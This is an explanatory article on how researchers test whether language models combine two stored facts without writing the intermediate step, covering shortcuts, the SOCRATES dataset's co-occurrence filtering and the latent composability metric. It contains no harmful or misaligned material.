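# Measuring whether language models recall and combine two facts without writing the intermediate step

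## Two-hop questions and the ways a model can answer them

A two-hop question is a question, or a sentence to complete, whose answer follows from two facts that share an entity. An example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". One fact connects the song with Stevie Wonder and the other connects Stevie Wonder with his mother, Lula, so a person who knows both can identify the singer and then recall his mother. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used this sentence to ask whether language models do the same when they have to answer without first writing "Stevie Wonder". A model's answer of "Lula" is only weak evidence that it combined the two facts, because it could have reached that word in several other ways.

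The parts of the question have names. 'Superstition' is the head entity, written e1. Stevie Wonder, whose name never appears in the sentence, is the bridge entity, e2, and Lula is the answer entity, e3. The words "the singer of 'Superstition'" pick out the bridge without naming it; they are its descriptive mention. Each fact is a triple of two entities and the relation between them: (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). Write r1 for "singer" and r2 for "mother", and treat each relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another. Then

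r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so r2(r1(e1)) = e3.

A function returns a single value, but a question about the world can have several correct answers. For example, many people have sung 'Superstition'. Yang and colleagues therefore aimed for facts with only one possible object, or with one that is the best known.

A one-hop question, such as "The singer of 'Superstition' is" or "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", asks for just one of the two facts. When researchers say a model knows a fact, they usually mean only that it answers the one-hop question correctly.

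### From the question to the answer inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Developers don't enter facts by hand. If the model can complete "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", it can do so because the weights changed in ways that helped it predict text about him. Nobody keeps a record of where the network stored the fact or how many copies it stored.

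Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the two main components: attention, which moves information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each position separately. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied models with 32 to 80 layers.

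Attention in these models only reaches back to earlier tokens, which makes the running example awkward. "Mother" comes before "singer" and "singer" before the title, so the model has processed the second relation before it has anything to apply it to. The last token of 'Superstition' is the earliest position where a hidden state could represent Stevie Wonder from the whole description, and the model has to produce the answer at "is". Biran and colleagues focus on these two positions. If the model does take both steps, it has to finish the first in some layer and still have enough layers left for the second.

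The difficulty goes away when a model may write before it answers. It can write "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder, and his mother is". The bridge is then ordinary text in the input, all the layers run again for each new token, and only a one-hop question remains. Reasoning written out in this way is called a chain of thought. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls it explicit, and calls reasoning that stays within the hidden states implicit. Implicit reasoning is also called latent, and in a latent test the model must answer at once, without writing an intermediate step.

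### Four routes to "Lula"

A model might have memorized the answer to the whole question, for example from a quiz in its training text that included both the question and the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a "regurgitating" model that outputs "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, without having learned how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related.

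Storage of this kind need not be word for word, since a model could also learn "mother of the singer of" as a single relation that leads from songs to people. Biran and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models split a chain of relations into hops or encode the composed relation as one. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) report some evidence for the single relation in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. For each of a range of tasks, they looked for one fixed shift that would carry the input's vector to the answer's vector in every example. The better such a shift fitted a task, the less trace they found of the intermediate entity (r² = 0.65 across tasks, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). One of their tasks goes from a film to its director's birth year, where a direct mapping is easier to imagine than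 it is for singers' mothers, because a film's title may hint at a decade.

The model could also use a cruder subject-object shortcut, in which the head entity, or part of its name, triggers the answer and the relations between them hardly matter. If "Superstition" and "Lula" often appear in the same documents, the title may be enough to produce the name. To catch such cases, Biran and colleagues deleted a relation, changing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to "The spouse of Imagine is", and discarded the question if a model still answered "Yoko Ono". Sometimes the head entity's name contains the answer. One item in Khandelwal and Pavlick's data asks for the headquarters of the company that makes the Toyota Alphard, and the answer is the city of Toyota.

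In a relation-object shortcut, the model ignores the song and guesses a name that often follows the wording of the relation. This would rarely work for mothers of singers, but it often works where a few answers dominate. For example, a model that always gives "Washington, D.C." as the capital of the country where a park lies will be right about every park in the United States. To detect this shortcut, Biran and colleagues deleted the head entity, leaving "The spouse of the performer is". The LessWrong forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* ("CoT" is chain of thought) instead uses question templates with so many possible answers that always picking the most likely one would score under 5%.

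Finally, the model might identify Stevie Wonder from the descriptive mention and use what it has stored about him to produce his mother's name. This is the route people mean by latent two-hop reasoning. The boundary between this route and the others is not sharp. The same post excludes descriptions such as "17th US president", because that phrase precedes Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model can treat it almost as another name for him. Answering a question that uses the phrase is therefore closer to one hop than two.

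The routes lead to different results when someone changes the question, or changes the model's hidden states while it processes the question. The table assumes that the model answers "Lula" before any change.

| Route | Put 'Thriller' in place of 'Superstition' | Delete the first relation: "The mother of 'Superstition' is" | Leave the question alone, but replace Stevie Wonder with Michael Jackson in the hidden states |
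|---|---|---|---|
| Composite fact stored whole | Right only if the model stored that composite too | "Lula" becomes less likely, as the wording no longer matches | Still "Lula" |
| Subject-object shortcut | Whichever name goes with 'Thriller' | Still "Lula" | Still "Lula" |
| Relation-object shortcut | Still "Lula" | Probably still "Lula" | Still "Lula" |
| Through the bridge entity | Michael Jackson's mother, if the model knows both facts | "Lula" becomes less likely, as no description of the singer remains | Michael Jackson's mother |

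Deleting the relation is an imprecise test because a model could supply the missing "singer" itself and still go through Stevie Wonder, in which case the filter discards a genuine success. Changing the second relation from "mother" to "father" helps detect the subject-object shortcut, which would still predict "Lula". Switching to another song by the same singer, such as 'Sir Duke', is also useful, because a model that goes through the bridge should answer "Lula" again even if no document mentions both 'Sir Duke' and Lula. But of the changes in the table, only the one in the last column distinguishes the bridge from all three alternatives.

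Lindsey and colleagues made a change of that kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the internal features that stood for Texas and switched on features for California, which they had found with a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They also report that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning in this example. This fits the view of Yang and colleagues that a model may add up the results of several pathways, from shallow matching of word sequences to real multi-hop reasoning. The Dallas case shows that the bridge route exists, but it is weak evidence of how common the route is, because Lindsey and colleagues chose to present their successes and their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

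### Right answer, represented bridge, used bridge

Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that the model answers "Lula". The second is that some hidden state represents Stevie Wonder while the model processes the question. The third, and strongest, is that the model uses this representation to produce the answer. Each claim can be true even if the next is false.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a model can answer two-hop questions correctly without a detectable intermediate item. They took Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, kept only the examples where it got both single steps and the composition right, and searched its hidden states for the intermediate item. The English antonym showed up clearly when the model had to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they could detect no director before the year appeared.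 Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to the presence of the intermediate item (r² = 0.22).

Even when the method cannot detect the director, the model may still represent them in some other form, although a second decoding method gave similar results. The prompts also gave only ten input-output examples before the test item. They left the relations unstated to avoid pushing the model towards composing, which a sentence that spells out "the mother of the singer of" might well do.

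We also can't assume that a model uses the bridge entity whenever it represents it. Biran and colleagues tried to decode the bridge entity at the end of the descriptive mention. Depending on the model, they succeeded in 46% to 75% of cases where the model answered the two-hop question correctly, and in 41% to 78% of cases where it could recall each fact separately but answered the two-hop question incorrectly. Representing the bridge entity is evidently not enough to produce a correct answer. The representation might simply come from predicting the next token, which a language model does at every position. For example, "Stevie Wonder" is a natural continuation of "the singer of 'Superstition'" whether or not the question is about his mother.

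Yang and colleagues measured the two steps separately in Llama 2 models and found much stronger evidence for recall of the bridge than for its use. In the largest model, with 70 billion weights, naming the right song in the prompt instead of another one strengthened the internal recall of the bridge in up to 78% of cases. When they increased that recall artificially, the output moved closer to the model's output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in at most 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

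A model can also use the bridge entity and still answer wrongly. It can identify Stevie Wonder, draw on what it has stored about his mother and give the wrong name, which is one reason Yang and colleagues compared outputs with each other instead of scoring them against the truth. A model can also know both facts and fail to combine them. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the same small Llama 3 model failed on 20% to 100% of the compositions whose single steps it could do, depending on the task. Latent composability is the rate at which a model correctly answers two-hop questions when it knows both facts, after researchers have removed the guessable and unusable cases. This filtering makes it more likely that the model reached its correct answers through the bridge entity, but only experiments on the hidden states can show that directly.

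### Why the route matters

A model that answers by first recalling Stevie Wonder needs to store his mother's name only once, and can reach it from any description that identifies him. A model that stores composite facts needs another copy of her name for every song. The difference matters to people who edit single facts in a model's weights after training, because correcting the name of Stevie Wonder's mother leaves the old name in the copies attached to his songs. Yang and colleagues conclude that editing the base facts will never be enough if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, and they cite earlier work in which edits failed to carry over to dependent facts. The route also bears on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, where a person reading its chain of thought would not see it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses two-hop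 questions as a case study of this ability. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps a model can add beyond two, as Pan and colleagues explain. In the tests of *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 but none of the models released since, every model was at or near chance on four hops.

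## Choosing facts so that the head entity does not give away the answer

Suppose a researcher asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. But Johansson is American, and many documents mention her together with the United States, so a model could get the answer from her name without working out the year. A correct answer is therefore very little evidence that the model combined the two facts. The simplest remedy is to replace the question with ones whose head entity doesn't point to the answer.

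Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), who also wrote the "Superstition" study, use the Johansson question to explain the problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They built a test set, SOCRATES (from "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), to avoid the problem. Their main rule is to reject any question whose head and answer entities appear together in even one of several billion documents.

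### Why a shared document is a warning sign

A subject-object shortcut can form when two names often occur together in the training text. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tested how much models rely on this shortcut in one-hop questions. For example, they asked whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" by just naming the place that occurs most often near his name. In their illustration that place is Chicago, which is the wrong answer. They studied 32 masked language models, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. The models had trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, both of which the researchers could search to count how often two names shared a sentence.

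A plain correlation between the counts and the answers wouldn't prove much. "France" often appears with "Paris" because Paris is the capital of France, so a model that knows the fact and a model that only follows the counts will both answer "France". The clean experiment would be to change the counts in the training text, retrain the model and see whether its answers change, but that costs too much. Elazar and colleagues estimated the effect from existing models instead. For each subject, they compared the object that shares the most sentences with it and the next most common object, in the same sentence pattern:

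effect = Σ_c P(c) × [P(model names the object | object ranks first, c) − P(model names the object | object does not rank first, c)]

Here c is one of five bands of co-occurrence count, ranging from at most one shared sentence to more than 1,000, and P(c) is the share of cases in band c. The researchers also wrote sentences that keep the type of answer but change the relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of". If a model still fills in "France", it is not using the relation.

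In BERT-base, a widely used model of this type, ranking first raised the chance that the model named the object by 18.5 percentage points. The effect was 14 to 17 points in four ALBERT models but only about 6 in a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained themselves, where the relation's wording had a larger effect (16.6 points). An imaginary model that is always correct would show an effect of 0.23, so correct knowledge alone does not explain these figures. The effect also varied greatly by relation. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, it was about 58 points for "capital of" and for manufacturers, but only 2 for places of birth, the relation in the Obama example.

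These estimates depend on the assumption that Elazar and colleagues measured everything that influences both the counts and the answers. They call this assumption strong and untestable. The models are also small and old by now, and each question has only one hop.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, examined 3,000 questions with two, three or four hops. In more than two thirds of them, the first and last entities appeared together somewhere in Wikipedia. The researchers then edited the weights of two models to change individual facts. If an edit moves the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, the host continent should change from Asia to Europe. If the model names France as the country but still answers "Asia" for the continent, it seems to have a direct link from the Games to Asia.

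GPT-J and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights gave the old answer to at least one of three wordings in 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the editing method, even though they answered all the one-hop questions correctly. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of the editing failures to shortcuts. Co-occurrence counts tended to be highest in the cases where all three wordings failed. When the researchers switched off the neurons they held responsible for the shortcuts, the old answers became less frequent, but by widely varying amounts. With one editing method, the rate fell from 31% to 21% in Llama 2 but barely changed in GPT-J.

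An old answer can also survive because the edit worked only for the wording of the one-hop question. The model could then still go through the bridge and find the old fact there. Entities that often appear together also tend to be famous. Among pairs that appeared together more than ten times, Ju and colleagues saw more shortcut failures than in the whole set, but also more successful edits. A high count may therefore mean that a model knows the entities well. It is a reason to distrust a correct answer, but it does not show that the model took a shortcut. A researcher with plenty of facts to choose from can still discard questions with high counts.

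### Pairing the facts

Yang and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a free database of triples, and paired those that share an entity. They wanted facts that are each well known but that nobody has a reason to mention together. They found that this was most likely when there were many possible bridges, many heads leading to each bridge and a good number of possible answers. Birth years meet all three conditions, since many people share each one and someone writing an actor's biography has no reason to mention that year's Nobel laureate in chemistry.

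They excluded chains such as the creator of a novel's main character, because that person usually wrote the novel. They also excluded relations with several correct answers, such as a person's children, and those with very few possible answers, such as blood type. They excluded marriages and company heads because these change, so models whose training data end at different dates would give different answers. That rule alone excludes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", which Biran and colleagues had used.

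The researchers kept eleven relations for the first hop and ten for the second. These formed 21 combinations, with a country, a city, a university or a year as the bridge. This caution narrowed the range of subjects. SOCRATES has no questions about families, songs or companies, so it can't show directly how often models compose facts like those in the "Superstition" example.

Even when the relations are suitable, particular entities can still be linked, as Johansson and the United States are. For each kind of question, Yang and colleagues therefore added conditions that they could check in Wikidata.

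| The question asks for | The researchers keep it only if |
|---|---|
| The host country, city or leader of an event in a person's birth year | The person was not born in the host country and is not a citizen of it |
| The winner of a prize in a person's birth year | The person and the winner have no country of birth or citizenship in common |
| The winner of a prize in a university's founding year | The university is outside the winner's countries of birth and citizenship, and the winner took no degree there |
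| The year in which a person's birth city hosted an event | The city is not a national capital, and the event did not take place in the person's birth year |
| The founding year of the university where a person studied | The person was not born in that year |

The first condition removes Johansson and would keep a Danish actor born in the same year. It prevents a model from answering correctly just by naming the person's own country. However, that country is the wrong answer to every host-country question that remains, so a model that tends to name it will do worse than one that doesn't. A model might identify 1984 correctly and still name the actor's home country because that association is stronger.

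Names cause a similar problem when the bridge is a country. The word "Washington" in "University of Washington" is enough to suggest the United States, and perhaps its national anthem, to a model that knows nothing about the university. For universities and birthplaces, Yang and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to list the countries that each name suggested. They instructed the models to look for place names and foreign words in a university's name and to consider a person's first name and surname separately. If either model listed the correct country, the researchers dropped the case. The International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea, and Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, both passed this check.

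This check keeps only names that are uninformative or misleading, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. It may also discard too many names, because a model told to guess from a name may still use facts it has learned about the person. A famous person's name could therefore fail the check even if the name itself reveals nothing.

### Searching 4.8 billion documents

For each of the roughly 100,000 remaining cases, Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could have seen the head and the answer together during training. Most developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers instead searched six public text collections containing about 4.8 billion unique documents in total. The largest, Dolma v1.5, has nearly 4.4 billion documents and was used to train OLMo, an open model. The others include text used to train BLOOM, T5 and GPT-2.

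The search covered all the names that Wikidata lists for each entity. A single document containing any name for the head and any name for the answer, however far apart, was enough to exclude the case. This is stricter than checking whether both names occur in the same training sequence, because developers usually split long documents into shorter pieces before training, and the two names may end up in different pieces.

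Only about 32,000 cases passed, and four of the 21 combinations had no cases left. Questions with a year as the bridge now far outnumbered the rest, so the researchers kept only a sample of them. The finished set has 7,232 cases.

Yang and colleagues also required the head and the bridge to appear together in at least one document in Dolma v1.5, and required the same of the bridge and the answer. They dropped a case if every open model they tested failed one of its one-hop questions, since that usually meant an obscure fact or a mistake in Wikidata's list of names.

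| Bridge entity | Questions | Share of SOCRATES | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | Winner of a prize in a person's birth year (4,484) |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | National anthem of a university's country (101) |
| University | 58 | 0.8% | Founder of the university where a person studied (33) |
| City | 33 | 0.5% | Year in which a person's birth city hosted an event (33) |
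| Total | 7,232 | 100% | |

Even after the sampling, more than 96% of the questions have a year as the intermediate answer, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects how models do on years. Yang and colleagues advise readers to look at each type separately, especially because models do far better on countries. But the country result is based on at most 166 questions, or fewer if a model fails some of the one-hop questions, and 123 of the 166 ask for a national anthem.

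The search shaped this mixture. A text about a university is likely to mention something else about its country, while a text about a person rarely mentions who won the Masters golf tournament in that person's birth year. The form of the answer probably mattered too. Some questions ask for a country's three-digit code or founding year, and such numbers appear in long documents for many reasons. A Nobel laureate's full name is much less likely to match by accident. Wikidata's names for the United States include "US", and the search ignored capitalization, so it would also have matched the word "us" unless the researchers treated that name specially. That could help explain why only 124 questions ask which country hosted an event in a person's birth year, while 1,389 ask for the city.

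### An audit of an older test set

Yang and colleagues also ran the search on Compositional Celebrities, an earlier test set by Ofir Press and colleagues. Its designers had tried to write questions unlikely to appear in training text, but they relied on judgement rather than counting co-occurrences. Fourteen of its 17 question types ask for something about a celebrity's country of birth, such as its capital or currency. Other researchers have since built on these questions. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), for instance, a study of models' internal processing, used only those 14 types in its experiments, with 117 countries as bridges.

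For 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%), the head entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document in Dolma v1.5. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's birth country, the figure was 100%. That leaves 1,278 questions with no shared document. (The paper's table misprints this total as 1,728, but its rows add up to 1,278.) Yang and colleagues point out that they searched only one collection and did not use every alternative name, so a fuller search would have found more such pairs.

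The 85.3% counts the questions that models might answer by a shortcut, so the share they actually answer that way may be lower. Two of the other types with a figure of 100% ask for the rounded latitude and longitude of the country. A number like 38 occurs in almost any long article about a celebrity, perhaps as an age or part of a date, but this gives a model little reason to connect the celebrity with a latitude.

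Of the 1,278 questions that pass, the largest group, 372, asks for the name of the birth country in Urdu, and another 417 ask for it in Estonian, Japanese or Russian. Most of these probably pass because English documents seldom contain the foreign name. A model could still associate the celebrity with the country and then translate the country's name. That is arguably a two-hop route, but the second hop depends more on vocabulary than on facts about the world.

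### Joining unrelated facts through a number

Another way to avoid suspicious pairs is to join facts from unrelated subjects. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt did this with integers in the test set that excludes "17th US president" as too close to a name. His first hop typically yields a number, such as the atomic number of an element, a person's age at death or the number of seats that a US state has in the House of Representatives. The second hop uses that number to pick out something else. For example, one question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, the French novelist Roger Martin du Gard. There is no obvious reason for a text to connect him with rubidium.

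Greenblatt also blocked loops, such as asking which element has the atomic number of oxygen, and left out prize years with more than one winner. His guessing limit of under 5% for the most common answer also applies to the intermediate values. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) sets a looser limit for a set of two-hop questions drawn from real-world facts. No answer may account for more than 20% of the questions for a given pair of relations, and each pair needs at least ten different answers. A model that ignores the head entity could still be right up to 20% of the time.

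Limits of this kind only protect against relation-object shortcuts. A model that associates rubidium with a particular novelist would benefit from that association however varied the other answers are, and Greenblatt did not search any corpus for such links. For some of his questions, a search would probably find documents that mention both the head entity and the answer. Another question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, which is 43. The 1943 laureate was George de Hevesy, who helped to discover hafnium, so a history of the periodic table could easily mention both him and technetium. The rule behind SOCRATES would reject the question, even though such a history names dozens of chemists and does not link de Hevesy to technetium in particular.

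I would not call either approach clearly better for this case, but the unrelated subjects do make a shortcut hard to imagine.

Many of Greenblatt's questions require arithmetic as well as the two facts, so a model can recall both facts and still answer incorrectly. Greenblatt also acknowledges that the questions are not very diverse.

The two methods produce similar questions. In SOCRATES, 5,118 of the 7,232 cases link a person, university or city to a prize winner through a year. Yang and colleagues started from ordinary facts about people and places, but their search removed most of the natural-looking questions.

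### Links that the search can miss

Pan and colleagues conclude from the research on shortcuts that the field needs "shortcut-free" evaluation. Searching public text can't fully rule out shortcuts for a model whose training data are secret. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that no model ever saw a head entity and its answer together, and they support their approximation by also checking the country questions with Google Search. Their dataset, SOCRATES, can be downloaded with the answers alongside the questions, so a newer model may have seen these pairs in training. To reduce this risk, their paper replaces the head entities in its printed examples with a placeholder, but the downloadable files need the real names.

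String matching also misses documents that refer to an entity in words outside Wikidata's list. A text may misspell a laureate's name, write it in another alphabet or say only "that year's winner". The researchers collected their facts in English, while many models also train on text in other languages. String matching can also produce false matches. Ju and colleagues counted 25,834 co-occurrences of "Fanta" and "Atlanta" in Wikipedia, which seems too high unless their search also matched words like "fantasy". False matches only remove some good questions from a test set, but a missed link can leave in a question whose head entity gives away the answer.

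Even a perfect search for the two names would miss a link through a third entity. The International Graduate School of English is in Seoul, and a model could go from the school to Seoul and from Seoul to the South Korean anthem without recalling the bridge entity, South Korea. Ju and colleagues explicitly count this detour as a departure from the proper chain. It still takes two steps inside the model, so a researcher testing whether models can chain facts might accept it, but it is a false positive when the test is whether the model used the bridge entity.

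A developer could also train a model on synthetic questions generated from a database like Wikidata, and these might include the same combinations of facts without appearing in any public corpus. Yang and colleagues consider this unlikely because models trained on such questions should do well on SOCRATES without a chain of thought, and the tested models do badly overall. This argument is reasonable for questions whose intermediate answer is a year, but much weaker for those whose intermediate answer is a country, because the best models do well on them.

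All these gaps could make models look better at composing facts than they are, but the choice of head entities may make them look worse. Wikipedia's article on a year lists both notable births and that year's Nobel laureates, so anyone famous enough to be listed appears in the same document as the answer, and the search removes them from the Nobel questions. The people who remain are generally more obscure. A model may answer correctly when asked directly for an obscure person's birth year, but recall it too weakly or too late to use it as an intermediate step in a longer question.

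## Asking the question and computing the rate

Even when the head entities contain no clue to the answer, a researcher has to interpret the model's replies. A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned one of the two facts. It may reach the correct answer, "Lula," by guessing or by first writing "Stevie Wonder," which reduces the task to a one-hop question. Yang and colleagues sort out these cases in a fixed order when they test models on SOCRATES, then compute a rate they call latent composability.

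### The order of the questions

The test starts with the two one-hop questions, "The singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The two-hop question counts only if the model answers both correctly, since a low score could otherwise result from missing facts. The check can still pass a model that guesses a one-hop answer, or fail one that has learned the fact but answers incorrectly because of the question's wording.

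The researchers then ask the model the two-hop question and instruct it to give only the answer. They compare the reply with a list of the answer entity's names, or aliases, so that a correct answer in a different form still counts. Khandelwal and Pavlick instead required an exact match, which would presumably reject "Washington" where the answer key has "Washington, D.C." Searching for an alias anywhere in the reply can accept wrong answers, because a search that ignores word boundaries will find "Niger" inside "Nigeria".

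Some replies contain the right name but are unusable as evidence. If the model names the bridge entity before the answer, it has written out the intermediate step despite the instruction. If it lists several candidates, it hasn't identified one as the answer.

| Reply to "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "Lula" | Correct, unless the model could have guessed it |
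| "Lula, the mother of Stevie Wonder" | The same, since the bridge comes after the answer |
| "Stevie Wonder's mother, Lula" | Unusable, since the bridge comes first |
| "Lula or Katherine" | Unusable, since the model gives two candidates |
| "Katherine" | Wrong |

Discarding unusable replies is reasonable, since they don't show what the model would have said if it had answered at once. But a model may break the instruction mainly on harder questions. The remaining questions are then easier than the original set, which raises the rate. Researchers should therefore report the number of discarded replies next to the rate.

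Finally, the researchers check for guessing by asking the model shortened versions of the question. One version leaves out the head entity ("The mother of the singer is") and another leaves out the whole descriptive mention ("The mother is"). If the model answers either one correctly, the researchers treat the question as guessable and don't count a correct answer to the full two-hop question.

Neither version mentions the song, so they can detect relation-object shortcuts but not subject-object shortcuts, which SOCRATES guards against with its document search. The deletion tests of Biran and colleagues can detect both kinds, because one test keeps the head entity and removes only the first relation.

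The versions without a head entity are also limited because "The mother of the singer is" is the same text for every song, so a model that always picks its most probable answer will give the same name each time. The check therefore finds only the questions whose answer is that name. For example, if a model asked for a country's capital guesses "Washington, D.C." by default but "London" when a name sounds British, the check will miss its correct guesses of "London".

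### Latent composability and the compositionality gap

Take only the questions whose two facts the model knows, and let R be the number of correct two-hop answers that are neither guessable nor unusable. Let W be the number of wrong answers, again leaving out unusable replies. Then

latent composability = R / (R + W).

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions, and it can recall both facts for 400 of them. It answers 60 of the 400 correctly. Of those 60 answers, 20 are guessable and another 5 are unusable, so R = 60 − 20 − 5 = 35. If none of the 340 wrong answers is unusable, W = 340. Latent composability is 35/(35 + 340), or 9.3%, compared with a naive rate of 60/400, or 15%.

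The older measure is the compositionality gap, introduced by Ofir Press and colleagues, who also created Compositional Celebrities. As *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* explains, it concerns two-hop questions that models get wrong even though they answer the corresponding one-hop questions correctly. The gap is one minus the naive rate:

compositionality gap = 1 − (correct two-hop answers / questions whose two facts the model knows).

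In the example, the gap is 1 − 60/400, or 85%. One minus latent composability is 90.7%, so subtracting one measure from 1 gives the other only if there was nothing to filter out. A small gap could mean that a model combines facts well or guesses well.

The rate also depends on the denominator. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap as the proportion of examples where a model solves both steps but not the composition. Read literally, that would be 340/1,000, or 34%, in the invented example. In their reported results, however, they divide by the number of examples where the model solves the steps, which gives 85%. Some tasks can be done in either order, such as getting from an English word to the Spanish for its opposite by finding the opposite first or by translating first. Khandelwal and Pavlick count such an example only if the model can do the steps in both orders.

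A rate from 375 questions comes with considerable uncertainty. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.093 × 0.907/375) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% Wilson interval, which suits rates near zero better than simply adding and subtracting two standard errors, runs from 6.8% to 12.7%.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions aren't independent. Most questions in SOCRATES ask who won a prize in a person's birth year, and many of these people share a birth year. If a model has trouble recalling a particular year's winner as a second step, it may fail for everyone born that year. One remedy is to estimate the interval by repeatedly sampling whole birth years, with all their questions, instead of single questions.

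### Guessable questions that the model gets wrong

Under the published rule, the researchers remove a guessable two-hop question from both the numerator and the denominator only if the model answers it correctly. A guessable question that the model answers wrongly stays in W and lowers the rate.

A model can guess the right answer from a shortened question but miss it on the full question if the full question contains a misleading name. Suppose a model's default answer to "The national anthem of the country where the university is located is" is the American anthem. Given an American university with a German-sounding name, it might wrongly switch to the German anthem.

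A symmetric rule would remove every guessable question, whether the model's two-hop answer was right or wrong. If 40 of the 340 wrong answers in the example belong to guessable questions, W falls to 300 and the rate becomes 35/335, or 10.4%. This is well within the original interval, but with 150 such questions the rate would be 35/225, or 15.6%.

The published rule can be defended on the ground that these failures are real. The model knew both facts, and even its default guess was right, yet it gave the wrong answer. But the rule removes the successes from one group of questions and keeps the failures, which distorts the rate. Suppose a model successfully combines the facts for the same share c of questions, whether or not they are guessable. With N questions that it can't guess and F guessable ones that it gets wrong, the two rules give

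published rule: cN / (N + F)
symmetric rule: cN / N = c.

The published rate is too low whenever F is above zero. If guessable questions are easier or harder to combine for some other reason, the symmetric rate applies only to the unguessable ones, but these are at least a clearly defined group. The symmetric rule also needs few extra queries, because all questions with the same relation wording share the same shortened versions. The researcher can ask each shortened version once and compare the reply with the answer to every question that shares it.

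Biran and colleagues filter out guessable questions before they separate correct from incorrect answers, so the filter applies equally to both. It removes between 10% and 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

### Comparing models that know different facts

Each model's latent composability is calculated using only the questions whose facts that model knows. A model that knows more facts is therefore tested on more questions, and the additional facts are likely to be more obscure. In the invented comparison below, this makes the better model look worse. The counts exclude guessable and unusable cases.

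| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose facts both models know | 45 of 300 correct (15%) | 60 of 300 correct (20%) |
| Questions whose facts only the larger model knows | Not counted | 20 of 500 correct (4%) |
| Latent composability | 45/300 = 15% | 80/800 = 10% |
| Comparative latent composability | 45/300 = 15% | 60/300 = 20% |

The larger model does better on the questions that both models are scored on, but its overall rate is lower because it is also scored on 500 harder ones. Yang and colleagues therefore also compute a comparative version of latent composability, using only questions whose two facts every compared model can recall.

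Adding one weak model to the comparison shrinks the shared set of questions and leaves mainly well-known facts, so every model's comparative rate can change even though the models haven't. Comparative rates from two publications therefore can't be compared if they used different sets of models. Guessing raises a similar problem because models may tend to guess different answers. Removing each model's guessable questions separately would again leave the models with different questions. Removing every question that any model can guess keeps the set the same for all of them but makes it even smaller.

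Some published counts can't be used to calculate a success rate. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, Biran and colleagues analysed 656 correct and 595 incorrect cases. To get groups of similar size, they sampled up to 100 correct and 50 incorrect cases for each type of bridge entity. They also required the model to know both facts in the incorrect cases, but only the first fact in the correct ones.

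### Keeping current models from reasoning before they answer

An instruction to give only the answer works if the model follows it. The main alternative is a few-shot prompt, which shows the model several solved examples before the test question. Khandelwal and Pavlick used ten examples, each containing only an input and its answer. Few-shot prompts suit models that have had only pretraining, because these models tend to continue a pattern more reliably than they follow a request. The examples also show how long an answer should be.

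But examples can also help a model guess. If ten example answers are all years from the 20th century, they indicate both the kind of answer expected and its approximate range. The shortened questions therefore need the same examples as the full question, or the check will underestimate how much the model can guess. An instruction reveals less about the answer, but models differ in how well they follow instructions, so one may produce many more unusable replies than another and skew the comparison.

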